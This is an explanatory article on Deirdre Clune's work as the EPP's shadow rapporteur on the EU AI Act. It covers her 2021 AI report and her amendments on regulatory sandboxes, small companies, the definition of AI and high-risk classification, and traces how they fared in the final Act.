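# Deirdre Clune and the EU AI Act: the EPP's shadow rapporteur in the internal market committee

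## Clune's role and her 2021 report on AI

Deirdre Clune is an Irish politician of the centre-right party Fine Gael who sat in the European Parliament from 2014 to July 2024. In her last term she was one of the negotiators of the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on AI. She is a civil engineer by training and, according to the EPP Group's *Deirdre Clune*, worked for several engineering firms, including Arup, and served in both houses of the Irish parliament. She belonged to the European People's Party group (EPP), the largest group in the European Parliament and also centre-right. Her official profile, the European Parliament's *Deirdre Clune*, lists her as a full member of the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) from 10 February 2020 to 15 July 2024.

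### The Act and its path

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a short list of practices, such as the indiscriminate scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and allows "high-risk" systems under conditions. Madiega (2024), in *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, describes high-risk systems as a wide range of systems that can harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A system is high-risk if it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a medical device, or if it serves a purpose on the Act's own list, such as screening job applicants. Chatbots and deepfakes are mostly subject to disclosure duties, and most other software has almost no duties under the Act.

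Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the company that develops it or puts its name on it) must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows the system meets the requirements. The provider often does this itself, but in some cases an outside body has to. Market surveillance comes after the sale. National authorities check products on sale or in use, and can demand information, order corrections or take a product off the market. A regulatory sandbox usually comes before both. The Act defines it as a "controlled framework set up by a competent authority" (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter VI*). A company develops and tests its system there for a limited time, under supervision and following an agreed plan.

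The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. Parliament gave the proposal to two committees, IMCO and the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), under a rule that makes them write one report and vote on it together. The draft report is dated 20 April 2022 (European Parliament, 2022). Members tabled their amendments that June, and the two committees voted on 11 May 2023. According to the minutes in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the full Parliament voted on 14 June 2023 to fix its negotiating position and on 13 March 2024 to approve the outcome. Between those votes, Parliament, the Council (the member states' governments) and the Commission held closed negotiations called trilogues. The European Parliament (2023) listed trilogue meetings in June, July, September and October 2023, and the negotiators reached a political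 agreement in December. Two years after Clune left, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation postpones the obligations for high-risk systems, bans AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, simplifies paperwork for smaller companies, and has been in force since 27 July 2026.

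### What a shadow rapporteur does

Parliament's rapporteurs, the members who draft a report and lead the negotiations on it, were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. The political groups also name shadow rapporteurs, who follow the file for their group and negotiate compromise texts with the rapporteurs. Two committees were in charge, so every group had two negotiators. The table follows the list in *Artificial intelligence act* (2024).

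| Political group | Negotiators on the AI Act |
|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | Deirdre Clune, Axel Voss |
| S&D (social democrats) | Brando Benifei (rapporteur), Petar Vitanov |
| Renew (liberals) | Dragoş Tudorache (rapporteur), Svenja Hahn |
| Greens/EFA | Sergey Lagodinsky, Kim van Sparrentak |
| ECR (conservatives) | Rob Rooken, Kosma Złotowski |
| ID (far right) | Jean-Lin Lacapelle, Jaak Madison |
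| The Left | Cornelia Ernst, Kateřina Konečná |

Clune was the EPP's shadow rapporteur in IMCO, and Voss, a German, held the same role in LIBE. The EPP was the largest group in Parliament but held neither rapporteur post, so it had to pursue its aims through Clune and Voss.

A shadow's work on the text starts in earnest once the draft report is out. She reads it for her group, and she and her colleagues table amendments, each of which adds, deletes or replaces wording. A big file attracts too many amendments to negotiate one by one, so the rapporteurs take all those on an article or a whole chapter and write a single text that they hope a majority can accept. The shadows negotiate over it in closed meetings and check with their groups whether their members will vote for it. The resulting text is called a compromise amendment. The first compromise in the European Parliament's *Draft Compromise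 Amendments on the Draft Report* (2023), dated two days before the committee vote on the AI Act, covers an entire chapter and two recitals (explanatory paragraphs in the law's preamble).

The committee votes on the compromise first. If it passes, the individual amendments it covers lapse without a separate vote. One example of the paperwork is the European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2021), a legal affairs committee document on another law, the Digital Services Act. Its entry for the first compromise lists three political groups but no individual members, and includes a remark that begins "If adopted".

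The voting record makes it hard to trace one negotiator's influence. An amendment can fall because the compromise absorbed its wording or because the negotiators rejected it, and the record looks the same in both cases. Some compromise texts do identify the amendments behind their wording. In one from July 2025, on applying and streamlining single market rules, the European Parliament (2025) printed the amendment numbers after each phrase, sometimes with the word "partly". These numbers link a phrase to an amendment, but they don't show who argued for the phrase in the meeting.

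Votes on compromises have a similar weakness as evidence. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that before the committee vote of May 2023, the shadow rapporteurs had agreed to support every compromise they had reached. Digital Watch's *European Parliament moves closer to adoption of AI Act* (2023) quoted a member who had told the news outlet Euractiv that all groups would have to back the deal and none could table alternatives. A ban on biometric identification stayed outside the package and got a separate vote because, Agence Europe reported, the EPP opposed it. Since a shadow rapporteur who voted for a compromise was keeping a bargain, her vote is good evidence of what her group could accept, but not of what she herself had wanted.

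The EPP has at times overstated Clune's role. The EPP Group's *World's first rules governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a press release from the day after Parliament's final vote, calls her "lead lawmaker for the drafting of the EU's AI Act". This is wrong, as she led at most for one group in one of the two committees. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the official summary of the committee report, credits the report to Benifei and Tudorache. The press release carries a notice that it gives the views of a national delegation, which may explain the overstatement.

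Clune also had a smaller role in the file, as a shadow rapporteur for the environment committee's opinion on the Act. She was a substitute member of that committee, which gave its opinion in April 2022 with Susana Solís Pérez as rapporteur. The title page of the committee report lists two other EPP members as rapporteurs for opinions: Eva Maydell, from Bulgaria, for the industry committee and Voss for the legal affairs committee (European Parliament, 2023). An idea that reached the Act from the EPP side could therefore have come through at least three members, including Clune.

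### The report of 2021

Clune led the drafting of one AI text, an own-initiative report (2020/2216(INI)), which is a report Parliament writes without a draft law to consider. It covered barriers in the digital single market and the use of AI for consumers, and responded to a group of Commission papers from February 2020, including a white paper that suggested a risk-based law on AI. Such reports were common at the time, and IEU Monitoring listed hers with several others, including Voss's on AI in a digital age and Vitanov's on AI in criminal law.

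IMCO adopted the report on 14 April 2021 by 39 votes to none, with five abstentions, all from the Greens. Among Clune's later counterparts on the AI Act, Hahn, Lacapelle and Konečná voted for it and van Sparrentak abstained. On 20 May the full Parliament adopted the text as a resolution by 571 votes to 17, with 105 abstentions. The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act one week after the committee vote, so the resolution refers to the white paper and does not mention the proposal.

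Much of the European Parliament's adopted resolution, *Digital future of Europe* (2021), is about legal certainty, the principle that people can tell in advance whether a law applies to them and what it requires. Parliament asked for legal clarity for consumers and businesses, and for guidance on how existing laws and a new AI law would fit together. It held that "only a clear and legally certain legislative framework" would secure safety and public trust. It also wanted AI to be "broadly defined" so that the rules could keep up with the technology. Clune, in the explanatory statement to her report (European Parliament, 2021), also favoured a broad, functional definition that would cover the widest range of products and services. Such a definition stays current for longer, but it reduces legal certainty because it leaves more makers of ordinary software unsure whether the law applies to them.

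The explanatory statement is the best guide to Clune's own thinking in 2021, because it is written in the rapporteur's name and members do not vote on it. Her main complaint was that member states were taking divergent approaches to AI, which she wrote would only hold the EU back. She saw weak enforcement of existing rules as a separate barrier. She also doubted that regulators had the specialist knowledge that AI would require, and suggested an EU centre of excellence to give them tools and keep national practice consistent. Parliament adopted the general point and asked for enforcement that works across borders and sectors, with closer cooperation between authorities. The closest the resolution came to her proposed centre was a network of AI research centres, which would train regulators among many other tasks.

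Parliament warned that needlessly complex rules could hurt the competitiveness of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs, which in the EU have fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets) more than that of other companies. It asked for funding, better access to data and a "fitness check for SMEs" before the Commission proposed legislation. It also wanted the Commission and the member states to use sandboxes, "consistent with the precautionary principle", to give start-ups and small companies a clear path to growth, and saw common testing conditions as a way to overcome the fragmented market. In her own version, Clune gave two reasons for having sandboxes, to protect consumers and to help small firms grow.

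Parltrack, a site that collects Parliament's records, has a page titled *Activities of Deirdre CLUNE related to 2020/2216(INI)*, which lists 20 amendments under her name from 26 January 2021, when she was the rapporteur. One of them asks for the fitness check, and it went into the resolution almost word for word. Parltrack also has amendments from the legal affairs committee, dated 15 December 2020, that ask for the same check. Clune may have taken the idea from there, or both may have taken it from a third party.

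Elsewhere the wording softened. Clune's January text would have kept administrative burdens "to a minimum", which Parliament changed to "proportionate". A phrase against "duplication or new barriers" disappeared, as did the "one in, one out" principle, under which the Commission offsets each new burden by removing an old one. Clune backed the principle in her explanatory statement, but the resolution only asks the Commission to "keep in line with its guiding principles". These changes are unsurprising, since the text drew 939 amendments, counting those to other committees' opinions, and needed votes from the left as well as the right. They show how much a rapporteur concedes even on a text with no legal force, and a shadow rapporteur has less influence than a rapporteur.

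Her public statements at the time were simpler. In the EPP Group's *Make Europe frontrunner in Artificial Intelligence rules* (2021), published on the morning of the committee vote, she said that AI had to be trusted to succeed in Europe and that businesses and start-ups needed "room for innovation". European Interest's *MEPs call for common set of rules on AI* quoted her reaction after the vote in nearly the same words, so this was a prepared line. At the plenary stage she stressed consumers' interests. Mangin's *European Parliament in favour of resolution to improve use of AI* quotes her as saying, "Consumers need to know when they are interacting with AI".

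An own-initiative resolution is not legally binding, but Parliament can use it to put a majority position on record ahead of legislation. The Commission answers in writing, as it did here, and can decline Parliament's requests. A more recent Commission reply, to a different resolution, summarizes Parliament's requests, then responds to them and lists what the Commission has done (European Parliament, 2026).

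Clune's 2021 report already covered small companies, sandboxes and legal certainty, more than a year before she co-signed amendments to the AI Act on the same themes in June 2022. Market surveillance, another of her later concerns, was less developed. The resolution has a good deal on enforcement but does not use the term. Her interest in these subjects therefore predates her appointment as shadow rapporteur. It is much more doubtful that the report influenced anyone else. The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 already had articles on sandboxes and on support for small providers, and a committee vote seven days earlier can hardly have put them there. However, Clune's list of contributors to the report includes four officials from the Commission's digital department, along with consumer and digital rights groups and several trade associations, so ideas may have passed between her and the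 officials before the vote, in either direction.

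## Amendments on small companies and regulatory sandboxes

Parltrack lists 511 amendments to the AI Act under Clune's name. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* reports that members had tabled some 3,000 by the end of June 2022, so she signed perhaps one in six. She usually signed with Axel Voss and Eva Maydell, and Parltrack's *Activities of Axel Voss related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists a similar number for Voss, 491. The three wanted more sandboxes on easier terms and more help for small companies than the Commission had offered. Their amendments on these subjects concern Articles 53 to 55 of the proposal, which became Articles 57 to 63 of the final Act.

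### What a co-signature shows

The European Parliament's draft voting list for the May 2023 committee vote has "Voss, Clune, Maydell", always in that order, beside amendments on subjects ranging from the Act's scope to the reporting of serious incidents. A co-signature shows that a member accepted a text, but not who wrote it. The three probably shared out the work, and any one of them may have done little more than agree to a particular line.

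The voting list marks a number of the three members' amendments as identical to ones in Voss's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (European Parliament, 2022). Eight of their deletions in Article 2 match amendments from Svenja Hahn's liberals and from the transport committee. Within the EPP, the German member Marion Walsmann and separate groups of Swedish and Polish members tabled rival versions of some of the same provisions.

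The voting list confirms that Clune signed all ten Article 55 amendments discussed below. The evidence for Articles 53 and 54 is less direct, because Parltrack shows those amendments under Voss's name without co-signatories. But Voss never appears without Clune and Maydell in the voting list's entries for Articles 1, 2, 55, 56 and 57, so Clune very likely signed the sandbox amendments too.

### Where the sandbox ideas came from

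Three months before the June amendments, Maydell wrote the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022). She argued that the Act did too little for innovation, especially for small companies and start-ups, in return for the obligations it placed on them. Her main proposal was an EU sandbox programme under the Commission. She feared that separate national schemes would fragment the single market and lead companies to seek out the most lenient country.

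Much of her wording reappears in June. Amendment 2288, which rewrites the opening paragraph of Article 53, ends with her sentence on the Commission's "complementary role" of helping states with less sandbox experience. Amendment 2342 repeats her proposal for an EU programme, including the reference to a new annex, and changes little except the programme's name. Her recital on carbon neutrality also reappears almost word for word, in a part of the law unrelated to sandboxes.

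However, the June text departs from Maydell's draft on who should run the sandboxes. Maydell wanted the Commission to set them up in collaboration with member states. Amendment 2288 gives the job to national authorities, and amendment 2305 changes her "Commission in collaboration with Member States" to "Member States in collaboration with the Commission".

The amendments on price, enforcement, liability and personal data have no counterpart in Maydell's draft. They could have come from Clune, Voss, group staff or someone outside Parliament. Clune's 2021 report had called for sandboxes and common testing conditions, but nothing as specific as these amendments.

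### Easier terms for participants

The Commission's text described what a sandbox had to provide if a member state chose to set one up. Amendment 2288 would have obliged national authorities to set up several, physical and digital, six months before the Act applied. Under amendment 2312, access would be free for everyone the authorities selected, although the authorities could recover exceptional costs "in a fair and proportionate manner". A company could stay as long as its project reasonably needed, up to two years, with a possible one-year extension.

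Amendment 2315 was the boldest of the group. The Commission had proposed that sandboxes leave the authorities' supervisory and corrective powers intact, and that any significant risk found during testing lead to immediate mitigation or, failing that, suspension. The amendment kept the first provision and deleted the second. It added that "no administrative enforcement action" would follow for breaches of EU or national law, provided that participants kept to the sandbox plan and its terms and followed the authorities' guidance in good faith. Parltrack runs deleted and inserted words together in this entry, so this account relies on a comparison with the Commission's text, which Maydell's draft reproduces.

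That promise is wide, because administrative enforcement includes fines as well as orders to correct a product or take it off the market. On its face, the clause also covered data protection and product safety law, since it wasn't limited to the AI Act. Amendment 2288 made identifying risks and testing ways to reduce them one of a sandbox's purposes, but stating that purpose didn't oblige anyone to stop a dangerous test.

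The Commission wanted sandbox participants to be liable under ordinary law for any harm their experiments caused to third parties. Amendment 2320 would have limited this liability to harm "intentionally inflicted", and only where the harm was known or reasonably foreseeable and nobody had made the "sandbox participants" aware of the risk. The drafting is poor. Anyone who harms people on purpose can foresee the harm, so the condition about foreseeability adds nothing. Elsewhere in the article, "participants" means the companies, so a company would be liable only for risks it had not been made aware of. The drafters presumably meant the people on whom a system is tested. Even on that reading, a company that injured someone through carelessness would apparently not have been liable.

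In Article 54, the Commission proposed to let sandbox participants reuse lawfully collected personal data, under a list of conditions, for systems that serve a substantial public interest, such as public health. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally lets a company reuse data for a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one, and its Article 6(4) lists the factors to weigh. Amendment 2367 added that reuse under the Article 54 conditions "shall be considered compatible", so a participant would not have to weigh those factors itself. This added a little legal certainty, but a recital in the proposal already presented Article 54 as a legal basis in line with Article 6(4) of the GDPR.

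Amendment 2360 mattered more to the people whose data a company used. The Commission had barred any processing in the sandbox that led to measures or decisions affecting them. The amendment replaced this ban with a weaker safeguard, a duty to respect their existing rights under data protection law.

In two amendments, the three sought to widen the use of sandboxes. Amendment 2302 would have let authorities supervise tests in real-world conditions at a participant's request. Amendment 2299 would have extended the scheme beyond the pre-sale stage to include systems that could comply fully only after an initial period on the market, "particularly for the case of general purpose AI Systems".

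### Favours for small companies

Under the Commission's Article 55, member states would give small providers and start-ups priority access to sandboxes, inform them about the law and, where appropriate, set up a channel for their questions. The article also required lower conformity assessment fees in proportion to a company's size. The June amendments kept all of this and would also have required states to make sandboxes affordable and reusable (2374), provide training as well as information (2376), and consult organisations that represent small companies and involve them in developing technical standards (2380). Standards matter because a system that follows the official ones is presumed to meet the Act's requirements. If only large companies help to write them, small ones may find them unworkable, as Maydell had pointed out in her draft.

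Other demands went well beyond AI regulation. Amendment 2384 proposed tax breaks for research, better access to computing power and data, an EU visa scheme for technology workers, temporary help with AI specialists' salaries, and exemptions from state aid rules for training. Amendment 2385 proposed less reporting and documentation, a single EU portal for companies wanting to operate in another member state, and a standard VAT declaration. Amendment 2386 would have allowed subsidies for assessment fees or a full exemption.

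The three probably did not expect all of this to become law, and the EPP seems mainly to have wanted to be seen asking for it. The AI Act's main legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, excludes fiscal provisions, so tax breaks and VAT declarations did not belong in the Act.

### One company under both texts

For example, a company of 15 people might write software to find fractures on X-ray images, and its product might be a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Under the Commission's text, the company can enter a sandbox only if its country has chosen to open one. It gets priority if it is eligible, but the text contains no rule on fees. It may be able to use hospitals' X-ray images, since public health is one of the accepted purposes. If tests show that the software misses fractures in elderly patients, the company must reduce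 the risk at once or stop. If a patient is harmed, the company is liable under the usual rules.

Under the amended text, the company can count on a sandbox in its own country. It can take part for free for up to three years in total, and it does not have to argue over whether it may reuse the images. When it finds the missed fractures, Article 53 no longer requires it to stop, although the authority's guidance may. As long as the company follows that guidance and the plan, it faces no administrative action. A patient harmed by the company's negligence would probably have no claim.

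The European Parliament draft cites the Commission's impact assessment for compliance costs of about €6,000 to €7,000 and an outside assessment of €3,500 to €7,500. (Some of the draft's figures have a stray zero, but the intended amounts are clear from the totals.) Together these come to €9,500 to €14,500, before consultants and the company's own audits. Halving the assessor's fee for a small company would save it €1,750 to €3,750. A complete exemption under amendment 2386 would save it €3,500 to €7,500, or roughly 37 to 52 percent of the total.

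A company of the same size that makes software for screening job applicants would save nothing from lower fees, because under the Commission's text it carries out the assessment itself and pays no outside body. Less paperwork would therefore have helped many small companies with systems on the Act's high-risk list more than lower fees would.

### What became of the amendments

Article 55 bypassed the usual process of compromise. Maydell's industry committee was an associated committee under Rule 57 of Parliament's rules, so the lead committees had to accept its amendments without a vote wherever it had exclusive competence. The European Parliament voting list applies this rule to the industry committee's amendments 75 to 80. Of the ten amendments Clune co-signed on Article 55, five fell as a result. The other five, including those on tax breaks and reporting, were marked "Covered" and not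 voted on. That remark looks procedural and doesn't show that the idea of tax breaks survived, since Maydell's draft contains nothing on them. In effect, Maydell shaped Article 55 through his committee's amendments rather than those he co-signed with Clune.

The sandbox articles did go through a compromise, and Parliament itself softened the most far-reaching proposals. Its position of June 2023 restored liability for any harm to third parties and replaced the ban on administrative enforcement with a ban on fines under the AI Act. It also kept free access only for small companies and start-ups. Sandboxes seem to have caused little trouble in the trilogues. By 19 September 2023, after only two trilogues, the negotiators were close to agreement on them, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament and EU Council negotiators close in on agreement*.

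| Subject | Amendments of June 2022 | The Act as it now stands |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Several, six months before the Act applies | At least one per member state, alone or jointly, by 2 August 2027 |
| Price | Free for all participants, apart from exceptional costs | Free for SMEs and start-ups, apart from exceptional costs |
| Length of stay | Two years, plus one | A period that suits the project, with possible extension |
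| Enforcement | No administrative action under EU or national law | No fines under the AI Act, or under other laws whose authorities supervised the system and gave guidance |
| Liability to third parties | Intentional harm only | Any damage |
| Reuse of personal data | Compatible with the GDPR if conditions are met | Public-interest purposes only, under conditions |
| Standards | States involve SME organisations | States facilitate SMEs' participation |
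| Assessment fees | Reduction, subsidy or exemption | Reduction according to size and similar indicators |
| Tax breaks, visas, salary support | Requested | Absent |

A few phrases from the amendments appear nearly unchanged in the Act. Article 58 uses the language of amendment 2312 to make sandbox access free for small companies while letting authorities recover some costs "in a fair and proportionate manner". Article 57 shares amendment 2303's aim to "facilitate and accelerate access to the Union market". These matches are limited evidence of the amendments' influence, because the Council was drafting its own version of the articles in 2022, and either side could have borrowed from the other or from a common source.

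The final Act restored most of the safeguards that the 2022 amendments had removed. Article 57 again requires mitigation of significant risks and lets authorities suspend a test, permanently if necessary. Article 59 combines the Commission's wording with that of amendment 2360 by forbidding both processing that leads to decisions affecting the people concerned and processing that affects their data protection rights.

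The Digital Omnibus of 2026 gave smaller companies further relief. According to the Future of Life Institute's text of the regulation, it extends simplified technical documentation to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown SME status. It also lets SMEs without partner or linked enterprises meet parts of the quality management requirements in a simpler way, an option the 2024 Act had limited to microenterprises. These changes are similar in aim to the request for less documentation in amendment 2385, but Clune had left Parliament by then and cannot be directly credited with them.

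The Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, to open a sandbox at EU level, with priority for small companies and small mid-caps. This revives Maydell's EU programme in a reduced form. The sandbox is for systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same provider and those that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. Few small companies make either kind, so the priority may help them little. The Omnibus did not change the rules on fines, liability or suspension.

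### Whether companies will come

National sandboxes have been slow to appear. The 2024 Act required every member state to have one in operation by 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus postponed the deadline by a year. In *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, describes the member states' preparations as at an early stage. Ahern sees difficulties in building the authorities' capacity and coordinating their work, and wants the Commission and the AI Board (the body that brings the national authorities together) to act decisively on common rules. Maydell had asked for much the same in 2022.

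Even a well-run sandbox might attract no companies, since participation is voluntary. Ahern gives three reasons companies may stay out: they worry about confidentiality, the authorities cannot relax the law for them, and taking part brings no presumption that the system conforms to the Act. A company that follows harmonised standards does get that presumption, without showing its files to a regulator months before launch.

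The 2022 amendments would have only partly met these concerns. Protection from enforcement comes close to relaxing the law, since a rule that nobody will enforce burdens a company little. But none of the amendments to Articles 53 to 55 offered a presumption of conformity. They might also have worsened the concerns about confidentiality, because amendment 2323 would have put the authorities' annual reports, or abstracts of them, online.

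There is a good argument for some protection, because a company that shows an unfinished system to a regulator may be providing evidence against itself, and a small company can't easily afford a fine or a long dispute. Without some assurance, the companies that would learn the most from a sandbox have the most reason to avoid it, and the authorities learn less about the technology they supervise. The good-faith condition also limits abuse, because a company that ignores the guidance loses its protection.

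However, the people on whom a system is tested have not agreed to give up anything. In the X-ray example, the company gains from the sandbox while the patient bears the risk. Amendment 2315 would have removed the express duty to stop a dangerous test, and amendment 2320 would have removed most claims for compensation. Together they went much further than needed to reassure an honest participant, who mainly fears a fine for a mistake made under supervision. The final Act seems better because it deals with that fear and leaves corrective orders and compensation in place.

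It does less about the missing presumption of conformity. Under Article 57, a company receives an exit report when it leaves the sandbox and, on request, written proof of what it did there. Market surveillance authorities and assessment bodies must take these documents "positively into account" and speed up the conformity assessment to a reasonable extent. That could shorten the wait for the X-ray company, but it would still have to pass the assessment.

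## Amendments on legal certainty and market surveillance

A company has to know whether its software counts as AI and whether the law treats it as high-risk before it looks for a sandbox. In June 2022, Clune, Voss and Maydell tabled amendments on both questions and on the authorities that would enforce the law. Clune's own views are less well documented here than on small companies and sandboxes. Her 2021 report dealt with the definition of AI and weak enforcement, and she spoke about definitions in May 2022, but most of the evidence comes from the amendments she signed with Voss and Maydell.

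The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List on the Draft Report* (2023) confirms this signature on the amendments to Articles 3 and 6 and on those covering incident reports, inspections and the procedure for cross-border cases. Parltrack again lists only Voss for the amendments to the recitals, the annexes and some of the enforcement articles, though Clune probably signed those too. For several biometric definitions, the voting list names Clune and Voss but not Maydell.

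### What counts as AI

The Commission defined an AI system by how its makers had built it. Article 3 covered software developed with a technique listed in Annex I that could produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The annex had three groups of techniques:

- machine learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which reason from facts and rules that people have entered;
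- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

The third group on the list includes methods that statisticians had used for decades before anyone called them AI, although a list appears to offer legal certainty because a developer can check it.

Amendment 906 replaced the reference to the list with a description of what a system does. The system takes in data about an environment, turns them into a model "in an automated manner (e.g. with machine learning), or manually", and uses the model to suggest outcomes. This wording is almost identical to a definition from the OECD, whose work on AI many governments follow. Amendment 357, to the matching recital, called for a definition in line with ones "that have found international acceptance" and for a distinction between AI and both classic software and simple, explainable methods "such as logistic regression".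 Logistic regression weights a few factors, such as income and past defaults, and turns the total into a probability. Amendments 3015 and 3020 deleted the second and third groups from Annex I.

These amendments were meant to improve legal certainty, so their inconsistencies are a serious flaw. Amendment 365 kept the list of techniques and the Commission's power to update it, although the definition in 906 no longer mentioned a list. Worse, a logistic regression model meets that definition, since it abstracts data into a model automatically and infers a result. The word "manually" means the definition also covers expert systems, which 3015 struck from the annex. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, so a bank with an old credit formula would have found one answer in the recital and a different one in the article.

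Amendment 357 clarified how the Act would apply to AI inside larger machines. The Act would cover only the parts that would become obsolete if someone switched the AI off. For example, it would cover a factory robot's vision software but not its motors.

The rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, favoured a broad definition of AI. The main reason for a broad definition is that harm depends more on what a system decides, and about whom, than on the technique it uses. Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly claimed debts from welfare recipients by averaging their annual income, which requires no machine learning. Exempting simple methods would also let providers avoid the Act by switching to one.

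The EPP argued that without a narrow definition of AI, makers of ordinary software would face duties written for opaque, self-learning systems. Other laws would still apply to these makers. In a recital proposed as amendment 612, the three noted that AI does not operate "in a lawless world" and cited laws such as those on data protection, product liability and anti-discrimination. The case for a broad definition seems stronger, because the heavy duties apply only to high-risk systems. A broad definition puts very little burden on the maker of a route planner, but it does put some on a small lender whose formula fits on one page. The amendments would have been stronger had they addressed the lender's case directly.

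Clune herself asked for a broad, functional definition in 2021. The definition in Amendment 906 is functional, but the recital and the annex amendments conflict with what she asked for. Either her view had changed by 2022 or she accepted her colleagues' view.

### How amendment 906 fell

The voting list contains 22 rival versions of the definition, at least seven of them from EPP members, including Swedes, Poles, Italians and a Frenchman. So in June 2022 the EPP had no single definition, only a leading one from its negotiators. Compromise amendment 12 covered the definitions, Article 4, Annex I and the related recitals. If it passed, amendment 906 and all the other versions fell, including the rapporteurs' own amendment 55. Had it failed, the committees would have voted on six other versions before reaching 906, and adopting any of them would also have made 906 fall.

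The list of amendments predates the vote and doesn't record results, but the outcome is clear from the text that the European Parliament (2023) adopted on 14 June. It defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, which can generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for explicit or implicit objectives. The definition no longer includes the list of techniques. Amendment 906 contains both "machine-based system" and "varying levels of autonomy", but so does the OECD's definition, so the wording may not have come from the amendment.

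Amendment 365 had included a request that lawmakers follow any change the OECD made to its definition during the negotiations on the Act. The OECD revised the definition in November 2023, and the final Article 3 follows the revision closely. It adds that a system may adapt after deployment and that it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules "defined solely by natural persons", but lists logic- and knowledge-based approaches among the techniques that enable inference.

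The table applies each version to four kinds of software. The entries are interpretations, and some are open to argument.

| Software | Commission, 2021 | Amendments, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that finds fractures on X-rays | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Credit score from logistic regression | Covered | Excluded by the recital, apparently covered by the article | Probably covered | Disputed |
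| Expert system that reasons from entered medical knowledge | Covered | Cut from the annex, apparently covered by the article | Probably covered | Covered |
| Payroll program with fixed rules | Arguable | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |

In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the definition of an AI system. They exclude systems that use established methods, "such as linear or logistic regression", for mathematical optimisation. Amendment 357 had sought a similar exclusion and gave the same example. But the guidelines are not binding, and it is uncertain how far the exclusion applies when a bank uses the same method to decide who gets a loan.

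### When a system is high-risk

Under the Commission's proposal, AI that was a regulated product, or a safety component of one, was high-risk only if an outside body had to assess that product. Amendment 1414 also required the product law itself to class the system as high-risk or something equivalent, and it limited the rule to "core and essential" safety components. EU law requires outside assessment for medium-risk medical devices as well as high-risk ones, so the X-ray company's software could have avoided the AI Act's high-risk label if it was a medium-risk device.

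Amendment 1428 deleted the Commission's condition about outside assessment to make room for the new wording. The Greens tabled an identical deletion, and the voting list pairs the two. The Greens and the EPP members almost certainly had different aims, so the identical amendments are weak evidence of agreement. Without a replacement, the deletion would have made more products high-risk, but the EPP members had put a stricter test in the opening sentence.

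The Commission's text also classed every use listed in Annex III as high-risk. Amendment 1436 would have classed a listed system as high-risk only if it would "make a final decision" that put health, safety or fundamental rights significantly at risk. Amendment 1445 would have left that assessment to the provider. For example, a program that ranks 400 job applicants and leaves a recruiter to choose from the top ten makes no final decision, so its provider could have declared that it was not high-risk, even though the program excludes the other 390 applicants.

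In the annex, by contrast, Amendment 3105 from the same package covered systems that "make or materially influence" decisions on recruitment, which fits the ranking program well. Amendment 3126 removed credit scoring from the list, and Amendment 875 exempted systems that affect only other businesses and no natural person directly.

Parliament's 2023 position kept the idea of a filter, but required a provider who thought a listed system posed no significant risk to notify the authority, which then had three months to object. The final Article 6 returns the decision to the provider, who must document it and register the system. In that respect it is closer to amendment 1445 than to Parliament's position. Its test is stricter than the one in amendment 1436, because a listed system is exempt only if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence a decision.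 A system that profiles people is never exempt, so the ranking program is high-risk after all.

The Council's text of December 2022 also exempted systems from the high-risk category if their output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The exemption for minor uses therefore had support well beyond the EPP, and Clune's signature on the amendment cannot explain why the exemption survived.

### Overlap with product law

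A medical device with AI in it falls under two laws, so its maker may have to prove similar things twice. The Commission divided the affected product laws into two sections of Annex II. The AI Act's requirements applied directly under the laws in Section A, including those on machinery, toys and medical devices, and became part of the normal product assessment. They did not apply directly under the laws in Section B, such as those on cars, aircraft and trains, and the Commission would write AI requirements into those laws later.

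The June amendments moved medical devices and in vitro diagnostics from Section A to Section B (amendments 3032 to 3041). The X-ray company would then have dealt with medical device law alone until the Commission updated that law. Amendment 3031 deleted radio equipment from Section A without adding it to Section B. Machinery stayed in Section A, but amendment 521 proposed that the Act's requirements take account of machinery law as well as the medical device laws.

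Parltrack lists several of these texts twice under different numbers. Amendments 521 and 522 are the same, as are 3032 and 3033. Parltrack's totals for Voss and Clune therefore overstate how many separate changes they proposed.

Other committees also proposed the amendments on Section B. Amendment 843, which exempted products in that section from nearly all of the Act, is identical to number 31 in Voss's legal affairs opinion. The transport committee also proposed the eight deletions that go with it, and they may well have started there, since that committee is responsible for cars, ships, trains and aircraft. Amendment 830, which extended the Act to importers and distributors, also appears in the legal affairs opinion, and the transport committee also proposed 799, a small addition on governance.

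The final Act left medical devices and machinery in Section A. To reduce duplication, it instead provides for a single conformity assessment and lets manufacturers include the AI documentation in the file they already keep for the product. The 2026 Omnibus went further for machinery, removing it from the Act's direct requirements and leaving the Commission to set AI requirements under machinery law, but medical devices stayed in. The 2022 amendments would have done the opposite, taking medical devices out and leaving machinery in.

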